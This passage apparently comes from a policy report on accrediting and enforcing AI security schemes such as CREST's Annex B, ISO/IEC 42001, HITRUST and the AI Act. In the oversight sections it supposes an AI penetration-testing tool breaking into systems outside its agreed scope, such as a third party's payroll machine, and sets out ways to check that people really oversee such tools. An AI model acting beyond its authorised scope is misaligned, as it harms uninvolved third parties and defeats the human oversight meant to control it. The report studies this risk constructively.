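UKAS interpreted existing clauses, while CREST wrote new ones in Domain 7 and Annex B. Some firms will have to deal with both. NCC Group, for example, would have to tell UKAS before using AI in its accredited laboratory, and Domain 7 covers its work under CREST.

There is a good case for interpreting existing standards instead of adding AI rules to them. The clauses on competence and confidentiality were already binding, so a certifier can't claim that it was free to paste client data into a chatbot before UKAS issued its bulletin. Guidance is also quick to update. Accreditation bodies in many countries recognise one another's work because they apply the same international standards, and if each added its own AI rules, a certifier with offices in ten countries might have to follow ten different sets. UKAS also couldn't rewrite ISO/IEC 17021-1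 alone, whereas CREST owns its standards and can change them itself.

A drawback of general clauses is that assessors can interpret them differently. One might treat AI drafting of an audit report as administrative support because a person signs the report, while another might call it decision support and ask for validation records. UKAS plans to add case studies to the joint bulletin. These would reduce such differences if they show real tools and the evidence that assessors accepted.

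New clauses make it clearer to everyone what to prepare. Under Annex B, for example, both assessors and clients have a reason to ask for the AI tool's log. But specific rules can become outdated, and Annex B's exclusion of fully autonomous attacks already looks at risk of this.

The difference in risk justifies much of the difference in method. A certifier's AI tool mostly reads documents, and its worst likely errors are an undeserved certificate or a leak of the client's data, both of which existing clauses cover. A penetration tester's AI tool can break into the wrong company's systems, and general rules on competence do little to prevent that. CREST was right to write something new for offensive tools. UKAS can reasonably wait to do the same unless certifiers start to let AI run large parts of an audit, because having a person make the final decision would then no longer be enough of a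 safeguard.

### Private certificates for AI security

Several private organisations sell or run their own AI security schemes, some more closely connected to national accreditation than others. HITRUST, a US organisation best known for security certificates in health care, offers an AI security certificate that companies can add to its general certificates. It requires up to 44 AI security controls, depending on the system, and an outside firm tests whether the company has them in place. HITRUST approves those firms, reviews their work and issues the certificate itself, so the scheme lies outside national accreditation.

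The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, runs the STAR for AI programme. At Level 1, a company publishes its answers to a questionnaire about its controls. When CSA launched the programme in October 2025, Level 2 also required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a check of the answers by CSA's own AI scoring tool. National accreditation can therefore cover the ISO/IEC 42001 part of Level 2, but not the questionnaire or the score.

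| Certificate or status | Main evidence | Who checks the assessor's competence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, from an accredited certifier | An audit of how the company governs AI | A national accreditation body |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The company's own answers | Nobody, as there is no outside assessor |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Scored answers and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A national accreditation body, for the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only, if the certifier is accredited |
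| HITRUST's AI security certificate | Tests of specified security controls | HITRUST |
| CREST's AI accreditations, for security firms | Mostly documents about the firm's methods | CREST, which assesses firms itself |

A buyer who wants to know whether the broadband company has protected its chatbot may learn more from HITRUST's tests of specific controls than from an accredited audit of AI governance, but would have to trust HITRUST that the testing firm is competent. The buyer should also ask for a recent penetration test of the chatbot, because even a properly implemented control may fail against a reworded attack.

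## How far the requirements can be checked and enforced

A requirement protects a buyer only if someone can check whether a company meets it and the company is penalized when it doesn't. A court or an accreditation scheme will struggle to punish a breach that nobody can demonstrate.

### Documents, processes and results

An assessor can read a document, watch how people work, or test a result. The table sorts sample requirements by the easiest check that would be reasonably convincing. The sorting is an illustration and doesn't come from the standards.

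| Requirement | Source | Cheapest convincing check | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy for people who report vulnerabilities | EN 304 223 | Document | Nobody reads the reports |
| Give reasons for leaving out a control | ISO/IEC 42001 | Document | The reasons are poor |
| Tell clients whether an AI supplier may train models on their data | CREST's AI principles | Document | The notice doesn't match the tool's settings |
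| Have competent people review AI outputs and intervene where needed | CREST's AI principles | Process | The reviewers approve everything |
| Keep an AI tool inside the agreed scope of a test | CREST's Annex B | Process, with the tool's log | The firm picked which log to show |
| Give an AI system only the access it needs | EN 304 223 and NIST's AC-06 | Result | Someone widens the access next week |
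| Resist data poisoning and other attacks | Article 15 of the AI Act | Result | The tester never tried the attack that works |

An assessor can check a disclosure policy in minutes, but testing a loan-scoring system with a serious attack takes days. People who run a scheme and want to keep its fees low therefore have a reason to collect documents instead of testing, even when the requirement is about results.

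Assessors can sometimes improve a simple check with little extra work. For the third row, an assessor could read the notice that the firm gives clients, then give the firm's AI tool an invented client file and trace which outside services receive it. If the file goes to a service that the notice doesn't mention, the firm has not met the requirement.

Most checks on processes depend on records. Under CREST's third principle, firms retain records to support "proportionate internal or external assurance where appropriate", but the principle sets no minimum period. If a firm deletes its AI tool's logs after 30 days, an assessor at the yearly renewal can examine only about 8% of the year's work. A client who learns in June that a January test strayed outside the agreed scope would find no log of it. If firms had to keep logs for 13 months, the assessor could pick any job since the last renewal,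 and the firm couldn't choose its best one.

In their joint bulletin on assessors' use of AI, UKAS (2026) and its German counterpart argue that one set of requirements for every use is "neither feasible nor appropriate". They want assessors to consider the particular system, its use and its context. This is a good argument against a universal pass mark, but a scheme could still require every applicant to state how many tests it ran, on which version and date, and how many failed. The acceptable number of failures could then depend on the context.

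### What would show that a person was in charge

Human oversight is probably the hardest common requirement to check. CREST's fourth principle calls for it, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

Suppose a security firm's AI tool makes 1,000 proposals during a test, and the tester approves them all. The firm has a signed policy on human oversight and a complete record of the approvals. Those documents would look the same whether the tool had made no mistakes or the tester had clicked "approve" without reading the proposals.

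The times in the log would help tell these apart. If the 1,000 approvals took 50 minutes, the tester averaged three seconds on each, which isn't long enough to check whether an address is in scope. Rejected proposals, with the tester's reasons, are also useful evidence. The assessor could ask the tester to stop the tool mid-task and measure how long it keeps running.

Planted errors would be better still. The firm could run the tool in a simulated network and insert 20 proposals that a competent tester should refuse, such as trying a stolen password on an outside supplier's payroll machine. A tester who approves ten of them isn't usefully overseeing the tool. Even a tester who refuses all 20 might miss up to about 14% of such proposals in the long run, at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86). That miss rate would be reasonable for clumsy wording in a draft report but far too high for attacks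 on other companies' machines, so the firm would also need a network rule that blocks them.

People check more carefully when they know an assessor is watching, so the firm should spread the planted errors over several months of ordinary work and not warn the testers. The same method would suit a certifier that uses AI to search logs, or a bank whose staff review an AI system's loan decisions. The bank could add invented applications with obviously wrong scores and count how many its staff correct.

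None of this settles what "appropriate" means in general. But if a firm can report how many planted errors its staff caught, and what else limits the damage from errors they miss, an assessor can judge that evidence instead of having only a policy and the firm's word.

### How quickly certificates age

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that the length of task models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

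If the trend continued for *t* months, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6), or about 10 in one year and 1,024 in three years. The table compares this growth with the time between checks and includes a more cautious case in which each doubling takes twice as long.

| Time between checks | Example | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7.2 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
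| 1 year | CREST renewal, or the smaller yearly audit for ISO/IEC 42001 | 10 times | 3 times |
| 3 years | Full ISO/IEC 42001 certification cycle | 1,000 times | 32 times |
| 4 years | Longest certificate a notified body may issue for an Annex III system under the AI Act | 10,000 times | 100 times |

Even in the cautious case, a certificate issued today would describe how a system withstood much weaker attackers than those it will face at the end of the cycle. A thousandfold increase in task length wouldn't make attackers a thousand times as dangerous, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and longer tasks don't translate directly into more successful attacks. The trend may also slow down. METR found that public models could handle tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, and a thousandfold increase would raise that to about 14 years of full-time work.

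Some kinds of evidence go out of date faster than others. A published disclosure policy will probably still be there next year. A record that staff followed a procedure stays informative until the staff or the tools change. A test in which 299 attacks failed is the strongest evidence of the three when it ends, but it goes out of date fastest because attackers may have a better model a month later.

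In its *Company Complaints Handing Process*, CREST reserves the right to a full reassessment every three years, on top of the yearly renewal. Yearly checks make sense for policies but are infrequent for attack tests. The usual reason for an earlier check is a change to the certified system, such as a new model, but attackers can improve even while the system stays the same.

A practical remedy would be to save each set of test attacks and rerun it, with new attacks added, whenever a much stronger model comes out. This would cost far less than a full audit. Certificates should also give the date of the last attack test separately from the date of issue, so that buyers can see the age of the evidence that goes out of date fastest.

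### Who can punish a breach

The consequences of a breach vary more than the requirements do.

| Regime | Who can complain | Who investigates | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST accreditation | A client, a potential client or CREST itself | CREST | Corrective actions, suspension or removal, a bar on reapplying, investigation costs |
| Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Customers and others affected | The certifier, with the accreditation body above it | Suspension, a narrower scope or withdrawal of the certificate |
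| Article 15 of the AI Act, once it applies | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | A national market surveillance authority | Fines, and orders to correct or withdraw the system |
| US federal contracts | The agency or a whistleblower | The agency and the Department of Justice | Loss of the contract, three times the government's loss, and a penalty for each false claim |
| Misrepresentation law in England | A customer who relied on a false statement | A court | Damages or cancellation of the contract |

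EN 304 223 and NIST's guidance have no row in the table because they are voluntary. A company can be penalized for ignoring them only if a contract, an agency or a law requires it to follow them.

If the broadband company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its chatbot reveals a customer's bill, the customer can complain to the company, then to the certifier, and then to the accreditation body about how the certifier handled the case. NABCB's *Complaints and Appeals Procedure* (2026) allows individual consumers to complain about certified organisations, certifiers and accreditation bodies.

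The customer could still lose, because the leak isn't necessarily a breach of ISO/IEC 42001. The company may have assessed the risk and formally accepted it. If the auditors find that the management system has seriously failed, the certifier can suspend the certificate, usually for no more than six months, and withdraw it if the company doesn't fix the problem. The customer gets no compensation from this process.

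The certifier also has a commercial reason to be lenient, since the company pays its fees. Oversight by the accreditation body is meant to counter that. UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* has sections on suspension, withdrawal and resignation, so a certifier can also leave voluntarily, as its clients can.

### How CREST handles complaints

Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025), a client should first try to settle a complaint with the security firm. If that fails, CREST acknowledges the complaint within three working days and expects to deal with the substance of most cases within eight weeks. Its head of governance and legal investigates, and its chief executive oversees the investigation. CREST can demand evidence and interview the firm's staff. It then sends the firm its initial view, considers the reply and, where appropriate, agrees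 corrective actions and deadlines with the firm.

If the AI tool in the earlier example had broken into the payroll machine, the payroll supplier would be the main victim. It couldn't use this procedure because it isn't the security firm's client, but it could go to the police or alert CREST, which can open a case itself.

The bank could complain only if its tender or contract with the firm mentioned CREST. CREST's code of conduct lets members do work outside CREST's rules if they say so clearly in those documents, and a buyer who overlooks that statement may lose the right to complain. A separate clause requires a member that isn't accredited for a service to say so in its report. This would give some protection to a client who bought a fully autonomous attack alongside an accredited test, provided that CREST regards the attack as a separate service.

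The firm under investigation has considerable influence over the procedure. It must agree to the process, and if CREST brings in outside experts to review the recommendations, the firm and the complainant must both approve them. This makes sense for a dispute over a late report, where both sides want a settlement, but is less suitable when a firm has let an AI tool attack a third party's network.

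For serious cases, CREST's code lists suspension, removal from membership and a bar on reapplying, which can be indefinite. CREST can also reclaim the cost of its investigation. The list is not exhaustive, but it includes neither fines nor compensation for the client. CREST's *Code of Ethics* (2023) adds that a breach may not always lead to sanctions. In it, CREST accepts no responsibility for the accuracy of members' claims in their applications and doesn't underwrite the results of their work.

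A firm that faces suspension or removal can appeal to CREST's International Council, and the managers who made the original decision take no part. CREST's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026) defines a council as a body elected by representatives of the member companies, so the firm's competitors and peers elect the people who hear its appeal. Some members might be glad to lose a rival, while others might hesitate to set a precedent that could later apply to them.

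Buyers learn little from CREST's investigations of complaints. CREST promises not to reveal information from an investigation to third parties, except for the most serious outcomes, such as removal. The procedure doesn't provide for publishing even anonymous totals. CREST could protect confidentiality and still report each year how many complaints about AI it received, how many it upheld, and what it required the firms to do.

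### The leaked exam material

The best-known test of CREST's discipline began in August 2020, when files about its examinations appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Some carried the branding of NCC Group, a Manchester security firm. CREST appointed an investigator who, according to its then president, Ian Glover, had no previous connection with CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) reports that the investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence. Of about 400 files, 25 contained material of concern.

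CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and exam candidates had breached its code and their non-disclosure agreements twice between 2012 and 2014. It held the company "vicariously responsible" as their employer. According to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021), the investigation took 12 months, and nobody has established who posted the files.

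CREST decided that the case fell below the threshold for expulsion, so NCC Group kept its membership but had to meet new security and process requirements. NCC Group (2021) accepted them and pointed out that the investigation had found no evidence that the company knew about the breaches or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage.

That outcome was defensible, given how old the breaches were. The more serious criticism concerns independence and openness. The chair of CREST's British body was a director of NCC Group. He stepped aside from the case, but the panel that considered the investigator's findings and made recommendations still consisted of NCC Group's industry peers, elected by CREST's members. In May 2021 CREST announced that the investigator's full report would stay confidential, which angered some in the industry, according to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on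 the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021). CREST published a report with its own conclusions that August, but outsiders couldn't compare them with the investigator's.

The SANS Institute, which also sells security certifications, told Muncaster that reputable outside boards should accredit certification bodies and audit them frequently. CREST's AI schemes still lack such outside checks.

The case also shows that disciplinary action depends heavily on evidence the firm doesn't control. CREST could investigate events from 2012 because someone had put the files online. An AI tool's log normally stays on the firm's systems, and if the firm has deleted it, an investigator may have nothing to examine.

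### Is accreditation enforceable where pledges aren't?

When CREST launched its AI requirements in July 2026, its chief executive, Nick Benson, told Infosecurity Magazine that they differed from voluntary agreements because accreditation is part of CREST's complaints and discipline processes. He said this lets CREST "take action and enforce compliance across the ecosystem". In the launch announcement, Simpson also described a move from voluntary commitments "towards independently verifiable assurance".

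Benson is right about the AI Charter, which CREST calls a voluntary commitment. A client could hardly prove that a firm had failed to support its principles. But an accredited firm has to meet written requirements, which CREST emails to anyone who fills in a short form. A client can compare the firm's conduct with those requirements and complain, and CREST can remove the firm.

However, "across the ecosystem" overstates CREST's reach, because CREST has no power over firms that never joined, and members can leave. Neither the code nor the complaints process appears to stop a firm from resigning during an investigation. If a firm resigned before CREST reached a decision, future clients might see only that its name had disappeared from the website.

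Benson's claim is true of the procedure but, for now, only partly true of its effect, because the force of the threat depends on whether a firm's clients require accreditation. A small consultancy whose clients have never heard of CREST would lose little by leaving, but a firm that sells CBEST tests would lose that business, because the Bank of England requires CREST accreditation for the work. Annex B is optional and the first cohort had only ten firms, so few buyers can be insisting on it yet.

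Pledges can sometimes be enforced too. Under English law, a customer who signs a contract because of a false statement of fact may be able to cancel it or claim damages. If a security firm writes to a bank that "a qualified tester approves every attack", and the logs show that nobody approved them, the bank has a good case, whether or not the firm belongs to CREST. "We oversee our AI appropriately" would be much harder to disprove. A specific promise in a contract can therefore protect a client better than a vague requirement in an accreditation standard.

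### Fines and false claims

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that breach their duties, including those in Article 15, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two is the maximum. A supplier of loan-scoring software with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. Misleading an authority or a notified body carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

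Authorities can use these powers against a breach of Article 15 only once the duty applies, which for loan scoring is in December 2027. After that, how well the powers deter neglect will depend largely on how often authorities investigate. Suppose the start-up has neglected its security and has a 1% chance each year of an investigation that ends in the maximum fine. Its expected loss is €3,000 a year, less than the price of a thorough penetration test. An order to withdraw its only product would be a stronger deterrent.

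Victims may not be much help in detecting attacks. If a bank refuses someone a loan, the applicant can't tell whether someone poisoned the model's training data. The bank might notice unusual losses, but it would need good logs to trace them to an attack.

US law deals with the detection problem by rewarding insiders. A supplier breaks the False Claims Act if it knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim for government money. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. An employee or another private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the proceeds.

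The case of MORSECORP, a defence contractor, shows how this works in cybersecurity. According to the Department of Justice, the company reported in January 2021 that it scored 104, on a scale from −203 to 110, for implementing NIST's security controls for contractors. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the true score was −142. It didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

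The government could show that the score was wrong because the scoring rules were precise. NIST's AI overlays contain no comparable score, and organisations can choose which suggestions to use. If a supplier falsely told an agency that it had "considered the overlay", the claim would be almost impossible to disprove. An assessor could log in and check a more specific claim, such as that the supplier's scoring service has a separate account with no access to the training data.

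### How voluntary rules become binding

The UK has already turned one voluntary security code into law. In October 2018 the government published a code of practice for internet-connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, with 13 guidelines. ETSI made it a technical specification in 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security rules took effect on 29 April 2024.

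The law covers only three of the 13 subjects. Manufacturers may not ship devices with a shared default password, must publish a way to report security problems, and must state how long they will provide security updates. All three are easy to check. An inspector can, for example, try the password on a new camera and look for the two notices on the manufacturer's website. The government left vaguer aims, such as resilience to outages, out of the first rules. The regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

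EN 304 223 has followed the same route so far. For consumer devices, the step from European Standard to law took almost four years. If it took as long for AI, the first UK rules would apply in late 2029. They would probably begin with requirements such as publishing a disclosure policy or telling users before a model changes. The requirement to withstand attacks could not be added until a test was agreed.

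Publishing a test method doesn't ensure that testers are competent. In 2021, ETSI published a test method for consumer devices. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* explains that an independent body, a customer or the manufacturer may carry out the assessment. The method requires testers to be competent but doesn't specify what competence involves. If ETSI's planned companion to EN 304 223 takes the same approach, buyers will need to ask who did the testing as well as which method they used.

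The EU made cybersecurity rules for wireless devices binding from August 2025, but it based the harmonised standards on a new series, EN 18031, instead of EN 303 645. It is taking a similar approach to AI security, where prEN 18282 is the planned basis for compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act and EN 304 223 is useful preparation.

Buyers can make a standard binding much faster than legislators can. Since 2014 the UK government has required suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security, for certain contracts that involve personal or sensitive information. A large bank could require CREST's AI accreditation in its next tender. But buyers may require certification because it is easy to specify, and small suppliers may then have to spend money on it that would have done more good elsewhere.

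Insurers can also enforce a standard, usually after something has gone wrong. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers argued that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could ask similar questions about AI, such as whether the payment system enforces a limit on the refunds a chatbot can issue. Asking whether the company's oversight is "appropriate" would be unwise, because neither side would know what the answer meant.

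### Does certification reduce incidents?

The most relevant evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, which covers five kinds of technical control: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. Its requirements are specific; for example, organisations must install updates for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days. A certificate lasts a year. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, includes a hands-on technical test.

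The UK government says that organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. This compares organisations that chose to adopt the controls with those that didn't. Only about 3% of businesses in the government's 2025 survey of cybersecurity breaches reported having the certificate, so its holders are unusual and may have been more careful to begin with.

Suppose certification has no effect, and careful organisations make one claim a year per 200 policies while careless ones make 15. If all the certified organisations are careful and 80% of the others are careless, the uncertified group averages 12.2 claims per 200 policies. The certified group would then make 92% fewer claims, purely because of who applied. Real organisations probably don't differ that neatly or that widely, so the controls probably do prevent some incidents, but the comparison can't show how many.

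St James's Place, a British wealth management company, required about 2,800 partner businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and reported an 80% fall in security incidents. Every partner had to take part, so the fall can't be put down to more careful businesses choosing to get certified. However, there was no comparison group, and other security measures or a change in attackers' behaviour could explain part of the fall.

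Such and colleagues at Lancaster University assessed whether the Cyber Essentials controls would protect small firms against 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. The controls fully or partly mitigated nearly all of them. This supports the idea that the controls cause some of the improvement, but the study assumes that firms apply them properly and doesn't measure how often real attackers succeed.

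Together, the three sources make a fairly good case for specific technical controls against common attacks, but they offer weaker support for the AI schemes. Limiting a chatbot's access to customer accounts resembles a Cyber Essentials control, so it is reasonable to expect similar benefits. A policy on AI use, or a management system that lets a company choose its own level of risk, is a different kind of measure, so the sources give less reason to expect those benefits from it.

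An insurer or a large bank could run a better study by requiring an AI security certificate from all its suppliers, choosing at random which of them must get it in the first year, and comparing the two groups' incidents before the rest get certified. If 5% of suppliers normally had an incident each year and certification halved that, the study would need about 900 suppliers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many suppliers with AI systems, so several insurers would probably have to pool their data.
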